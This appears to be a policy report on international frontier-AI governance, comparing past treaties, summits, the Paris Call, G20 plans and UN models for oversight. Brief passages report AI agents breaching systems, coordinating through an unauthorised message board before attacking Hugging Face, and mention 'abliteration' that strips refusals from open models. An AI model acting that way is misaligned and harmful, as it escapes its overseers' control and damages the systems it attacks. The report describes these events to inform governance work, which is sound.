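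| Oslo cluster munitions treaty (2008) | Norway, with a core group including Ireland, Mexico and New Zealand | 15 | Just over 110 states | United States, China, Russia | Binding ban and destruction of stocks |
| Christchurch Call (2019) | New Zealand and France | 2 | More than 50 governments, plus technology companies | China, Russia; the United States until 2021 | Voluntary commitments on terrorist content online |
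| Leaders' call for a pandemic treaty (2021) | About two dozen leaders, with the head of the World Health Organization | 50 | All members of the organisation could negotiate | United States, China and Russia at the start; the United States at the end | Treaty adopted in May 2025, with a key annex left for later |

The landmine coalition kept its treaty strong even though that meant losing the United States. Canada's foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, closed a conference in Ottawa in October 1996 by inviting governments to return within 14 months to sign a ban. During the final negotiations, the United States asked for exceptions, including one for the mines that protected South Korea. The other governments refused, and the United States stayed out. They could go ahead without it because they had left the UN's usual disarmament talks, where any country could block an agreement.

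That choice produced a clear rule but did not remove the threat from countries that stayed out. Finland, Estonia and Latvia, which all signed the September call, left the landmine treaty around the turn of 2026 because they feared an attack by Russia, which had never joined. A frontier AI agreement could come under similar pressure if its members came to believe an outsider was gaining a dangerous lead.

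To attract more signatories, the organisers of the cluster munitions treaty banned the weapons but allowed members to take part in military operations with countries that still used them. This made it easier for American allies such as Britain, Germany and Australia to sign. A similar compromise may be useful for AI, since many potential members depend on American models and would hesitate to sign anything that disrupted their access to them.

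The Christchurch Call is closest in form to the September call. A terrorist killed 51 people at two mosques in Christchurch in March 2019 and broadcast the attack on Facebook. Two months later New Zealand's prime minister, Jacinda Ardern, and Macron launched a set of voluntary commitments with 17 countries, the European Commission and eight technology companies. The companies later turned their existing forum on terrorist content into an independent organisation with procedures for handling crises. The Trump administration declined to join, citing free speech, but the United States joined in 2021 under Biden.

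Ardern and Macron involved the companies from the beginning, which made quick results possible but a binding duty unlikely. Støre and Stubb called for mandatory testing, a stronger demand, but did so without the companies.

### The pandemic treaty

The campaign for a pandemic treaty most resembles the September call in how it began. Charles Michel, then president of the European Council, which brings together the EU's national leaders, proposed a treaty in November 2020. On 30 March 2021, Michel, about two dozen presidents and prime ministers, and Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, the head of the World Health Organization (WHO), published a joint article supporting the idea. Sánchez and Ramaphosa signed both the article and the September call. The American, Chinese and Russian presidents did not sign the article. The White House said it was concerned that treaty talks could distract from the fight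 against Covid-19.

The article was as general about what governments would have to do as the September call had been, but it specified a treaty, to be hosted by the WHO. The WHO's constitution already gave its members a way to adopt treaties, and its staff could organise the talks. In December 2021 its members set up a negotiating body open to all of them. The first co-chairs came from South Africa and the Netherlands, whose leaders had both signed the article.

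The original leaders no longer controlled the idea once they had moved it to the WHO. All 194 member states could take part, including the United States and China, and the negotiators worked by consensus. The hardest dispute was over what countries would receive in return for sharing samples of dangerous viruses and bacteria. Richer countries wanted laboratories to get the samples quickly. Many poorer countries, which had waited for vaccines during Covid-19, wanted a guaranteed share of whatever companies developed from the samples.

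The negotiators missed their May 2024 deadline and got another year. In January 2025 Trump began to withdraw the United States from the WHO, and American officials stopped taking part in the talks. The remaining countries agreed on a text in April, and the WHO's assembly adopted it on 20 May 2025. In a committee vote the day before, 124 countries supported it, none opposed it and 11 abstained.

They reached agreement partly by leaving the hardest part, the detailed rules for sharing samples and products, to an annex that the assembly planned to consider in May 2026. Countries cannot sign the treaty until the assembly has adopted the annex, and the treaty takes effect only after 60 countries have ratified it. Participating manufacturers would then make 20 per cent of their production of pandemic vaccines, treatments and tests available to the WHO during an emergency, at least half of it as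 donations. The treaty also explicitly gives the WHO no power to order lockdowns or vaccinations, a reassurance to governments and critics worried about sovereignty.

The organisers of the September call can take some encouragement from this history. Neither the United States nor China signed the leaders' article, yet both joined the negotiations, so a great power that is absent at the launch may still join later. China stayed to the end, and the remaining countries finished the negotiations after the United States withdrew, although they lost a major vaccine producer and a large source of money.

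It also suggests that they should settle early where any negotiation will take place. Stubb kept the form of the AI institution open to avoid losing support, and this probably helped recruitment. But the pandemic treaty's supporters took only eight months to go from an article to a negotiating body because they had named the WHO from the start. The signatories of the September call would have to agree on a host before they could begin.

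Few of the original leaders were still in office when the pandemic talks ended. Erna Solberg signed the article as Norway's prime minister, lost an election that autumn, and left the negotiations to her successor Støre's government. If the September call leads to talks of similar length, many of its signatories will also have left office by the end. Officials will need a mandate and a budget that outlast the leaders' personal interest.

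### Where the comparisons fail

A country that joined the landmine treaty could carry out most of its duties at home, by ordering its army to stop using mines, closing any factories and destroying its stockpiles. Each new member therefore reduced the danger, whatever the United States or China did. Most signatories of the September call have no frontier developer, so they cannot reduce the danger from AI in the same way. For example, a promise by Iceland or Kenya to test every frontier model developed on its territory would have no effect.

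The pandemic treaty also depends on companies, but its original supporters included Britain, France and Germany, whose large pharmaceutical industries meant they could offer something others needed. France's signature gives the September coalition one frontier developer, Mistral AI, while OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta are under American jurisdiction.

The harm from frontier AI is also harder to demonstrate. Campaigners against landmines could show leaders the injured and count the mines. Covid-19 had already killed millions of people when the pandemic article appeared. The July breaches showed that AI agents could get out of control, but the damage was limited, and the worst outcomes that leaders fear have not happened. A government that doubts they will happen can more easily refuse burdensome duties.

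The greatest difference may be how fast AI changes. A landmine works much as it did decades ago, so negotiators could take their time over the definition. When leaders called for a pandemic treaty in March 2021, ChatGPT did not exist. By the time the WHO adopted the text, hundreds of millions of people were using it. An AI treaty that also took 50 months, starting in September 2026, would arrive in November 2030, and any list of dangerous abilities its drafters wrote at the start would be out of date. The drafters would have to leave the technical limits to a body that could revise them, and governments would have to trust that body with more power than they were willing to give the WHO.

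## What can leaders agree at AI summits, the G7, the G20 and the European Council?

Leaders already discuss AI at regular meetings, where they can reach agreements without first negotiating a treaty. At the AI summits and in the G7, they have acknowledged the risks of frontier AI and asked companies for voluntary safeguards, but they have not required anyone to test a model. The G20 includes both the United States and China, and either can block an agreement. The European Council, where the EU's national leaders meet, can start the process of making binding law, though only for the EU market.

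### The AI summits

Governments have held four AI summits since 2023. Support for the final texts has grown, but the most precise promises about safety date from 2024.

| Summit | Supporters of the text | Who represented them | What they agreed on safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley, November 2023 | 28 countries and the EU | Ministers and a few leaders | Frontier AI could cause catastrophic harm; governments should study the risks together |
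| Seoul, May 2024: leaders' declaration | 10 countries and the EU | Leaders, online | AI institutes should cooperate |
| Seoul, May 2024: ministerial statement | 27 countries and the EU | Ministers | Governments should develop shared risk thresholds |
| Paris, February 2025 | About 60 countries and organisations | Leaders and ministers | AI should be safe and trustworthy |
| New Delhi, February 2026 | More than 80 countries and organisations | Leaders and ministers | Voluntary cooperation on trustworthy AI |

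In Seoul, ministers agreed to prepare proposals for the thresholds at which a model's risks would be severe unless someone reduced them, aiming to have them ready for the next summit. Sixteen companies, including OpenAI, Google and Meta, made stricter promises. They said they would publish their own thresholds, and would not develop or release a model if they could not keep its risks below them.

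Governments and companies expected to define these "red lines" in Paris, but the summit "went the other way", TVC News reported. France and India, the joint hosts, had chosen a broader programme. RUSI, a British defence research institute, sharply criticised the result. Its *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?* says the organisers left so little room to discuss risk that participants presented companies' safety frameworks in hotels around the city. Meanwhile, Macron announced €109 billion of private investment in French AI.

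The AI Action Summit's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025) covers only civilian uses of AI. Its main themes include energy consumption and safety, according to BetaKit's *Canada looks to strike balance between AI innovation and regulation*. The press freedom group Reporters Without Borders welcomed the statement's reference to reliable information but complained that governments had not committed to concrete measures.

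Counts of the Paris AI Declaration's signatories differ. The total is 58 in the Brussels Times' *58 countries, excluding the United States, agree on open, ethical AI* (2025) and 62 in Reporters Without Borders' *Seven recommendations for Paris AI Declaration to turn into action*. The higher figure probably includes organisations such as the EU and the African Union Commission, which also signed.

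The New Delhi summit's emphasis was even further from Bletchley's. Macron opened his speech there with the story of a Mumbai street vendor who could not get a bank account ten years earlier and now takes instant digital payments, according to Digital Watch's *Keynote-HE Emmanuel Macron* (2026). The United States and China both supported the final declaration, which promoted voluntary cooperation. Switzerland has offered to host the next summit in Geneva in 2027.

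### Did support grow because the safety promises weakened?

The length of each list in the table depends partly on how little the text required of its signatories, but also on whom the host invited. Britain invited a small group to Bletchley, so the declaration could never have had 60 supporters. The Paris summit drew participants from more than 100 countries, though some came from companies and universities rather than governments.

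The hosts' choice of subject probably explains much of both trends. A summit on investment, energy and development gives more countries a reason to attend than one on the dangers of a few companies' models, and it leaves less time to discuss those dangers. The safety promises may therefore have become weaker without anyone weakening them to get more signatures.

Mild wording did not always bring in the most important governments. The United States and Britain refused to sign the Paris statement, and Starmer's spokesperson complained of too little "practical clarity on global governance". Their close allies Japan and Australia did sign, according to ThePrint's *Sharpening divide over global governance of AI palpable* (2025).

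At Bletchley, by contrast, the United States and China had both signed a warning that AI could be catastrophic. China did not join the later ministerial statement in Seoul, where governments took a first step towards common risk thresholds. One case cannot show that the thresholds were the reason, but it fits the idea that governments agree more readily to warnings than to duties.

The September call demands mandatory testing, which makes it stronger than any of the summit texts, yet 31 countries backed it within five weeks, slightly more than Bletchley had. But the Bletchley list included the United States, China and Britain, which between them had most of the leading developers and the first AI institute. A demanding text can evidently attract about 30 governments, though it is harder to attract the ones with authority over the companies.

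### The G7

The G7 has seven members, all rich democracies, so its leaders can agree on more detail than a summit of 60 governments. They launched the Hiroshima process on advanced AI in May 2023, under Japan's presidency, and had a code of conduct for developers by the end of October. Under the code, developers should test models before release, including with outside testers, look for misuse afterwards, and share information about incidents. Since 2025 the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries, has collected companies' own reports on how they follow the code.

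The code is voluntary, which places it at level 2 on the support scale. But it covered most of the subjects in the September call three years earlier, and the United States supported it. Its main weakness is that companies describe their own conduct and nobody is responsible for checking what they write.

Each year's G7 president decides how much attention the group gives to safety. In September 2024, as Canada prepared to lead the G7 and France to host the Paris AI summit, Trudeau and Macron promised to coordinate their work on "safe, secure and trustworthy AI" (Government of Canada, 2024). By the following February, Trudeau was calling the electricity supply for AI a key G7 priority (Global News, *Trudeau says powering AI without compromising climate change is a G7 priority*, 2025). Carney had replaced him by the June summit, where the leaders' AI statement was mostly about helping governments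 and small businesses use the technology.

France took over the G7 presidency in 2026 and returned to the subject of risk. On 17 June, leaders met the heads of AI companies at the Evian summit, where Macron called on democracies to regulate advanced AI together. He stayed in contact with the companies and in November brought many of the same people together again, according to ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas para impulsar la seguridad* (2026).

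### The Paris Call of November 2026

That second meeting, on 9 November, produced the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. It is the only text discussed here that governments and frontier developers signed together.

The official lists of signatories differ. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists six governments (Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway) and ten companies: Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI, Sakana AI and Synthesia. It also lists four civil society groups, including LawZero, the safety organisation of the Canadian AI scientist Yoshua Bengio.

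The Dutch government's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), published the next morning, lists nine governments. The extra three are Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom. Late signatures probably don't explain the whole difference between the lists. The three governments could have joined overnight, because the text was open to new supporters, but the Dutch list also leaves out Sakana AI, and an update is unlikely to have removed a company that had signed.

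A mistake looks more likely. According to the French presidency's statement in ABC Color, the nine governments are France and the eight whose leaders attended the meeting, so someone may have copied the list of participants. Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*, still counted six countries on the evening of 10 November, so six is the safer number. Even if Burnham and Takaichi did sign, they stay at level 2, because their own statements that month had already put them there.

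The Dutch version and the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) call for urgent results in transparency, incident reporting, risk management "and verification", but the Canadian version omits verification. The host's version is probably the final one, although the mention of verification adds little because the signatories do not explain who would verify what.

#### What each side promised

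The signatories divided the work as follows:

- Developers promised to disclose what their models can do, where they fall short and what risks the companies know about. They also promised to support independent evaluation and to build in ways of shutting a model down, even during training and internal use.
- Governments promised secure channels through which company employees and others could report serious risks without losing their jobs or facing legal retaliation. They also recognised a need for laws that settle who is responsible when AI causes large-scale damage, including damage across borders.
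- Governments, developers and researchers promised to build a common framework for evaluating frontier models and to publish the results that are not sensitive in a shared public collection. They would also agree on how to classify incidents and warn one another quickly about serious ones.

The shutdown promise is the most relevant to the July breaches, because a company that can stop a model during a test has a way to end an intrusion once it notices one. But the promise covers only models that a developer controls. Mistral AI and other developers publish some models for anyone to download, and they cannot shut down copies that other people run.

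The signatories mention a related problem, "abliteration", or altering a downloaded model so that it no longer refuses dangerous requests. Developers "acknowledge" this risk but do not promise to address it. They also want to preserve the benefits of open models, which several signatories sell or host.

Developers promise to support independent evaluation only "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" and in line with their existing arrangements. A company that already lets one outside team test its models could argue that it doesn't have to change anything.

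The strongest sentence in the Paris Call commits the signatories to "strict compliance" with safety standards that national authorities set or recognise, under those authorities' oversight. This mostly repeats existing law in the EU, and it requires nothing in a country without standards for frontier models. It could still help a government that wants to write such standards, because OpenAI and Anthropic have now publicly accepted that an authority may supervise a model from development to use. The commitment comes close to level 3, but it doesn't require the standards to include tests, so the Paris Call remains at level 2.

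#### Who stayed out

The United States and China did not sign, and neither did Google or Meta, Stanciuc reported. Bessent, the American treasury secretary, took part in the discussion, so the US government was willing to listen. Google and Meta had joined the companies' pledge in Seoul, and both signed Trump's White House Accord six weeks before the Paris meeting. They are evidently willing to make voluntary promises, so they must have had some other reason for not signing, which neither had given when the call appeared.

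Safety groups disagreed about whether to support it. LawZero signed, while CeSIA, a French AI safety centre, told Stanciuc that the text was too weak. The article noted that the signatories had set no shared limits on risk. This criticism is fair, especially since governments had promised in Seoul two and a half years earlier to work on such limits. BetaKit added that it was unclear how anyone would enforce the commitments, or how much they could achieve without the United States and China.

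#### How it differs from the September call

| Subject | September call | Paris Call |
|---|---|---|
| Signatories | Governments | Governments, companies and civil society groups |
| Testing | "Mandatory pre-deployment testing", with nobody named to impose it | Independent evaluation "where appropriate" |
| Stages covered | Mainly before release | Training, internal use and release |
| Dangers named | Unauthorised access to computer systems | Cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control |
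| Thresholds | States should meet when models cross them | None |
| International institution | Explore creating one | Explore whether a "cooperation mechanism" on incidents would help |

Støre and Stubb wrote the stronger demands, but Macron got companies to accept some duties in writing. The results differ because different parties had to agree. OpenAI would probably not have signed a demand for mandatory testing that it could not shape, and governments writing without the companies had no reason to soften such a demand.

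Macron's text is also more precise about what evaluators should look for. Støre and Stubb left this open, and their expert groups will need an answer. They could take one from the Paris Call, which Norway and Finland both signed and which lists the September call among the efforts it builds on.

For practical work, the signatories rely on a network of AI institutes that grew out of the Seoul summit and is now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The American institute is a member, so American experts can help develop common tests if Trump's government lets them, even though he has not endorsed the Paris Call.

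### The G20

The G20 consists of 19 countries, the EU and the African Union, which together produce 85 per cent of the world's economic output, according to the UK government's *Growth and opportunity set to be at the heart of UK-hosted G20*. It is a natural place for Burnham to seek a global agreement on AI because its summits bring together the United States, China and most other large economies.

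#### Consensus and the power of the chair

The G20 has no founding treaty, no permanent staff and no formal votes. By custom, its leaders publish a joint declaration only if every member accepts the wording. Any country can therefore remove a sentence it dislikes, and members often settle for language vague enough for everyone to accept.

In 2019, G20 leaders, including Trump and Xi, endorsed a set of AI principles based on the OECD's at their summit in Osaka. Under the principles, AI systems should be safe, transparent and accountable, but each government decides what to do about it. A similar agreement is the easiest result to imagine in 2027.

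Members do not always follow this custom. At the Johannesburg summit in November 2025, which the United States boycotted, the other members issued a declaration over American objections. Burnham could also seek a declaration without American support, but an AI agreement without the United States would lose the main advantage of going through the G20.

A different country chairs the G20 each year. It chooses the priorities, organises the preparatory meetings, writes the first drafts and invites guests. The United States used these powers in 2026 to focus on less regulation, energy and new technology. Trump also announced that he would not invite South Africa, one of the original signatories of the September call. PoliticsHome reported that the Miami summit, on 14 and 15 December, was expected to be "slimmed-down" because of his administration's doubts about such meetings.

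A new chair can change direction just as quickly. When Starmer's government confirmed that Britain would host the G20 in 2027, it said the subject would be growth, trade and investment. Ten months later, Burnham told the UN General Assembly that AI would be "at the heart" of Britain's presidency.

#### Burnham's plan

Burnham wants "a single set of global principles and standards", according to NDTV's *UK To Put AI At Heart Of Its G20 Presidency In 2027* (2026). He argued that elected governments should take the fundamental decisions about AI and not leave them to chance. His model is the G20's response to the 2008 financial crisis, when it set up small working groups to write principles that each country then put into effect, according to ABC Color's *Burnham anuncia una alianza de IA con EEUU para proteger "infraestructuras críticas"* (2026).

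The proposed plan was named the "Manchester Compact" on 30 November. Under it, countries would support human intervention in advanced AI, incident reporting and independent safety checks, according to EconoTimes' *UK PM Burnham Puts Human Control of AI at Center* (2026). Leaders would consider it at a summit in Manchester on 27 and 28 November 2027, dates that Sputnik's *媒体：2027年G20峰会主题将是制定人工智能全球标准* (2026) took from a report in The Economist. Burnham admitted in that report that finding controls acceptable to both Washington and Beijing would not be easy.

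The strengths of the 2008 model are speed and flexibility. The working groups began after a summit in Washington that November, and by April 2009 leaders meeting in London had created the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial rules and reviews how its members apply them. The board cannot compel anyone and did not need a treaty. A similar board for AI could start within months of a decision and revise its standards as models changed, which would avoid the delays of the pandemic treaty.

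But banks in 2008 were in a very different position from AI companies now. Some banks had already failed, and governments were paying to rescue others. Regulators in every major country could already inspect banks and withdraw their licences, so they could enforce an international standard at home. The American government also wanted the reforms. Today, most countries have no regulator with comparable powers over frontier developers, and Trump opposes "globalist" rules.

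British officials seem aware of the difficulty. enikos.gr's *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI*, which relayed a Politico analysis on 4 December, quoted a senior figure who wanted to build something close to a "coalition of the willing". Another thought success would be a huge victory for middle powers. Few people knew what form the compact would take. Burnham was likely to begin with private talks and avoid any major announcement when he took over from Trump in Miami.

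Quiet talks make sense with a government that might reject a public proposal on principle, but they leave Burnham without early commitments from the countries that already agree with him. At least six G20 countries had endorsed the September call by the end of October. Burnham could give their governments places in the working groups and, as chair, invite Norway, Finland and Singapore as guests.

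He could also split the agreement into general principles that all G20 members accept and a stricter text that willing countries sign. Brazil did something similar in 2024, when it launched an alliance against hunger at the Rio summit and more than 80 countries joined by choice. Countries could sign a voluntary text on testing without anyone else's permission. The risk is that Trump and Xi would approve the principles, ignore the stricter text and still share the credit.

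Burnham said in November that waiting until the Manchester summit would be too slow. As chair, Britain could ask ministers before then, in the first half of 2027, to agree on common categories for AI incidents. The United States and China need such categories anyway for their new emergency channel to work. This would achieve less than a compact, but it would show whether the two governments will agree to anything in writing.

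### The European Council

The 27 leaders of the European Council discussed AI in Dublin on 13 November 2026, at their first meeting devoted to the subject. Arthur Mensch, the head of Mistral AI, spoke to them about competitiveness, and Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate who left Google in 2023 to warn about AI, spoke about its effects on society.

Competitiveness seems to have received more attention. Infocom (2026) reported that a preparatory note by the European Council's staff listed Europe's dependence on foreign suppliers for chips, computing power, cloud services and advanced models. Von der Leyen estimated that "tech sovereignty" would require at least €500 billion of investment, according to The Brussels Times. Four days after signing the Paris Call, Macron said that Europe had "no time to lose" and should invest more and decide faster, as reported in Boursorama's *L'Europe veut saisir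 le "tournant" de l'IA* (2026).

Macron's two messages are compatible, because if Europe had its own frontier developers, it could regulate them directly. But a government that has funded a national champion may be reluctant to delay the company's next model for a safety test. Leaders have not yet had to choose, because Mistral AI is behind the largest American developers.

The discussion also covered international cooperation on the safety of advanced systems. António Costa, who chairs the European Council, said that public trust required clear oversight. He thought the EU's experience with the AI Act would help it shape international standards in the G7, the G20 and the UN, Infocom reported.

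Leaders do not adopt formal conclusions at informal meetings like the one in Dublin, so the discussion committed nobody. Even at formal meetings they do not pass laws, but normally agree on a direction by consensus. The Commission then proposes legislation, and national ministers and the European Parliament vote on it. This is slow, but it results in requirements that companies must meet to sell in the EU. A declaration by an AI summit, the G7 or the G20 cannot create such requirements by itself.

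The AI Act already requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to evaluate them and report serious incidents to the Commission. The European Council could therefore strengthen oversight without new rules by giving the Commission more money and experts to enforce those duties. However, its members would have to agree on this despite their different priorities. Only ten of the 27 governments are known to have endorsed the September call by late October.

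Leaders will return to AI on 5 February 2027 at Alden Biesen in Belgium. Estonia and Finland have already given them a specific proposal to decide on, a common response to serious AI incidents. If the other leaders ask the Commission to prepare one, companies outside the September coalition, such as Google and Meta, will also have to deal with it because they operate in the EU.

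## Can the United Nations create the oversight body the leaders asked for?

A majority of the UN's 193 members could create a body to recommend AI standards and collect incident reports, but could not empower it to examine a company's models without the consent of the company's home country. For most frontier developers, that country is the United States, which voted against even a scientific panel in February 2026.

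### What the UN has already created

The General Assembly, where every member has one vote, adopted two resolutions on AI in 2024. The United States drafted the first, on safe and trustworthy AI for development, and China drafted the second, on helping poorer countries build their own AI skills and equipment. Both passed without a vote, so in 2024 Washington and Beijing could still accept the same UN texts on AI. In September 2024 leaders agreed to set up a scientific panel and a regular dialogue, and the Assembly created both in August 2025, again without a vote.

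The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 members, who serve in a personal capacity. They publish an annual report on AI's opportunities, risks and effects, based on existing research. They are not allowed to cover military uses, and their findings should inform policy without prescribing it. They do not test models and have no right to demand information from companies.

The Global Dialogue on AI Governance is an annual meeting of governments, companies and researchers. The Assembly scheduled the first for Geneva in July 2026 and the second for New York in 2027. Participants do not negotiate rules, but the co-chairs summarise the discussion afterwards. Estonia, an original signatory of the September call, became co-chair with El Salvador, so a supporter of the call helps write the summary.

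By February 2026 the United States no longer went along with this work. When Guterres proposed the Panel's members, the American representative asked for a recorded vote and called both the Panel and the Dialogue a "significant overreach", according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members* (2026). The Assembly appointed the members by 117 votes to two. Only Paraguay voted with the United States, while Tunisia and Ukraine abstained.

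WTOP News' *UN approves 40-member scientific panel on the impact of artificial intelligence* (2026) reported that the United States, in objecting to the Panel, refused to cede authority to bodies that authoritarian governments could influence and complained that the selection of members had not been transparent. Guterres said he had chosen the members from more than 2,600 candidates after a review by three UN bodies. The Panel includes two American and two Chinese members.

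The Panel published a brief on AI agents as world leaders gathered in New York that September. The brief described how OpenAI's agents had coordinated through an unauthorised message board before they attacked Hugging Face, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026). The Straits Times reported that the Panel warned that current safeguards were "unravelling" and called for them to change. The brief gives diplomats an account that does not come from a company or a rival government. But because the Panel relies on existing research, it could explain the breaches only after others had investigated them.

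### The divided vote of November

Interest in AI at the UN has grown quickly but has not produced agreement. The Center on International Cooperation noted that 128 of the 194 speakers in the General Assembly's annual debate raised AI in 2026, up from five in 2022.

In late November the Assembly's Second Committee approved a Russian draft resolution on AI by 79 votes to 57, with 47 abstentions. The committee handles economic questions and includes every member state. The draft supported the work of the Panel and the Dialogue, according to RAPSI's *Комитет Генассамблеи ООН одобрил российский проект резолюции по ИИ* (2026). It also affirmed the UN's role in discussing civilian AI. The United States and the EU objected, according to EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026).

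Russia's deputy ambassador, Dmitry Chumakov, attributed the resistance to Western countries. He said the draft's supporters wanted a digital future without "diktat" from a few states and corporations, according to Vesti's *Комитет Генассамблеи ООН принял предложенную Россией резолюцию по ИИ* (2026). *UN AI Vote Splits 79-57 as China Backs UN Rules* (Mills, 2026) also presents the vote as Western opposition to a Chinese-led push for universal rules.

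America's European allies had voted for the Panel nine months earlier, so they probably objected to Russia's authorship or to particular wording more than to the Panel itself. The later vote is still a warning to the organisers of the September call, because governments that agree on having a UN process can divide over a text about it, depending on who drafts it.

### The Security Council session of 23 September

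France held the Council's rotating presidency in September 2026 and convened the session, which its foreign minister, Jean-Noël Barrot, chaired. The Council had discussed AI in 2023, 2024 and 2025, but the Center on International Cooperation described this as its first meeting specifically about the safety risks of increasingly capable systems. A European diplomat quoted in The Straits Times' *AI leaders to brief UN amid warnings* said the key question was whether interacting algorithms could one day start a war. That risk would bring AI within the Council's responsibility for peace and security.

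Sam Altman and Dario Amodei both asked for international help with standards and incidents. Altman wanted common ways to measure models' abilities, a fast system for classifying and reporting incidents, and secure channels for sharing newly found weaknesses, according to Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026). Amodei proposed narrow agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons. He also wanted ways for states to assess frontier models and verify what others were doing, and international reporting of serious incidents, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *AI chiefs press UN for global safety rules* (2026).

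These requests overlap closely with the September call. They weaken the argument that companies would resist every request for information from an oversight body, although neither executive offered to let the UN inspect his company.

Yoshua Bengio, who co-chairs the Panel, went further in *Professor Yoshua Bengio's speech at the UN Security Council*, calling for governments to license frontier AI as they do medicine, aviation and nuclear energy. Developers would have to carry liability insurance and show independent experts that a system was safe to train as well as to release. The speech may make it easier for Washington to portray the Panel as a future regulator, even though the Panel's mandate does not allow it to prescribe policy.

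The five permanent members disagreed about who should make the rules:

- France wanted countries to write them together within the UN and build a global system of governance.
- Britain's foreign secretary, Ed Miliband, said companies could not be left to protect the public, and that governments had to ensure safety and transparency.
- China's ambassador, Fu Cong, supported better regulation, emergency response and cross-border cooperation. He also accused "certain major Powers" of seeking digital hegemony, according to dpa-AFX's *China Rejects 'quest For Digital Hegemony'; US Dismisses Global AI Governance*.
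- Russia wanted each state to decide its own controls, and any international dialogue to proceed by consensus, according to Xinhua's *安理会讨论人工智能发展与安全风险应对* (2026).
- The United States told other countries to legislate for themselves. Kratsios wanted the UN to share best practices that would help them do so, The Indian Express' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful* reported.

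Russia and the United States were therefore closer to each other on this point than either was to France. Russia's position also seems to conflict with its November draft, unless Russia wants the UN to host discussions without producing rules.

The session was a briefing, at which members hear from experts and make statements. Reports of it mention no resolution or agreed text.

### Three functions and three models

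Under the September call, an international institution would set standards, enable verification and convene states when models cross capability thresholds. Aviation and nuclear energy offer examples of the first two functions. Guterres had cited both fields as precedents when he addressed the Council in September 2025, according to Webdunia's *AI को मानवता का भाग्य तय नहीं करने दिया जा सकता* (2025). The closest example of the third is an emergency meeting procedure.

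| Function | Model | Legal basis needed | Funding | Access needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Setting standards | International Civil Aviation Organization | A resolution for voluntary standards; a treaty for binding ones | Members' dues; the aviation body's regular budget exceeds 100 million Canadian dollars a year | Test results and incident reports, mostly through national regulators |
| Enabling verification | International Atomic Energy Agency | A treaty and an agreement with each inspected state | Members' dues; the nuclear agency's regular budget exceeds €400 million a year | Models, training records and data centres |
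| Convening states | Emergency meeting procedure | A resolution, or a short treaty that obliges states to notify others | A small permanent staff | Prompt notice when a test result crosses a threshold |

#### Standards: the aviation model

At the International Civil Aviation Organization, a council of 36 elected countries adopts minimum standards by a two-thirds vote. A standard takes effect unless a majority of all member countries object. A country that does not follow a standard must tell the organisation how its own rules differ.

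The organisation leaves aircraft inspections to national regulators and audits those regulators. If a country's standards are too low, other countries can refuse to recognise its certificates, and its airlines may lose routes.

An AI council with the same powers could revise capability thresholds every year without a new treaty. But most countries have no frontier AI regulator for it to audit. Governments would also find it harder to block a model than an aircraft, because people can reach a model over the internet or download a copy.

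#### Verification: the nuclear model

Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency can enter a nuclear site because the country has signed an agreement with the agency. They measure the nuclear material, install cameras and seals, and compare what they find with the country's own records. If a country breaks its agreement, the agency's board can report it to the Security Council.

An AI model is a file that someone can copy and move, so inspectors would have no material to weigh. They would probably start with data centres, which are large and use a great deal of electricity. To learn what a company had trained there, they would need its records and some access to the model. Companies would want guarantees that inspectors could not pass their secrets to a competitor or a foreign government.

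The nuclear agency also needs consent to inspect where the danger is greatest. The five nuclear-weapon states recognised by the Non-Proliferation Treaty accept inspections only at civilian sites that they offer. On the same terms, an AI agency might have full access to a data centre in Norway, but only the access that the United States and China chose to grant to theirs.

The agency's history is more encouraging about timing. President Dwight Eisenhower proposed it in 1953 and it opened in 1957, but most countries did not have to accept full inspections until after the Non-Proliferation Treaty took effect in 1970. An AI agency could likewise begin with research and voluntary visits. Unlike an AI agency, though, the nuclear agency had the support of the United States, then the leading nuclear power.

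#### Emergency meetings

The UN already has ways to bring states together at short notice. Any member can bring a dispute that might endanger peace to the Security Council, and no permanent member can veto the decision to hold a meeting. If a veto later prevents the Council from acting, nine Council members or a majority of all UN members can have the General Assembly meet in emergency session within 24 hours. But nobody has to tell the UN when an AI model crosses a threshold.

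The treaty on early notification of nuclear accidents offers a way to fill that gap. Governments adopted it in September 1986, five months after the Chernobyl disaster, and it took effect the following month. It obliges a country to warn others promptly if an accident could spread radioactive material across a border. The negotiators finished quickly because the duty was narrow and almost every government could imagine needing the warning.

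A similar AI treaty could require governments to notify one another of dangerous test results and meet within days. This may be the easiest of the three functions to agree on because it would need no inspectors, but it would be unreliable without the other two. Governments would first have to agree on the thresholds for a dangerous result, and a company that tested its models poorly or hid the results could prevent the meeting from happening.

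### What the UN's rules allow

The General Assembly can create a subsidiary body or open treaty negotiations by a majority of the members voting yes or no. At the turnout of the two AI votes in 2026, between 60 and 69 yes votes would have been enough. By late October, 31 countries had backed the September call, so its organisers would have to at least double their support or persuade countries outside the call to vote for a particular resolution.

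The General Assembly would not need American agreement to create the body. In September 2026, the United States and a few other countries blocked consensus on a declaration on pandemics. Seventeen days later the Assembly adopted it by 153 votes to three, according to Global Issues' *General Assembly adopts pandemic declaration, but not by consensus* (2026).

Funding is a greater difficulty. Budget decisions require a two-thirds majority, and the United States and China together are responsible for about 42 per cent of the UN's regular budget. The United States has often paid late or withheld part of its share, so a body it opposed would be safer with voluntary contributions. But donors can lose interest or try to influence the body's work.

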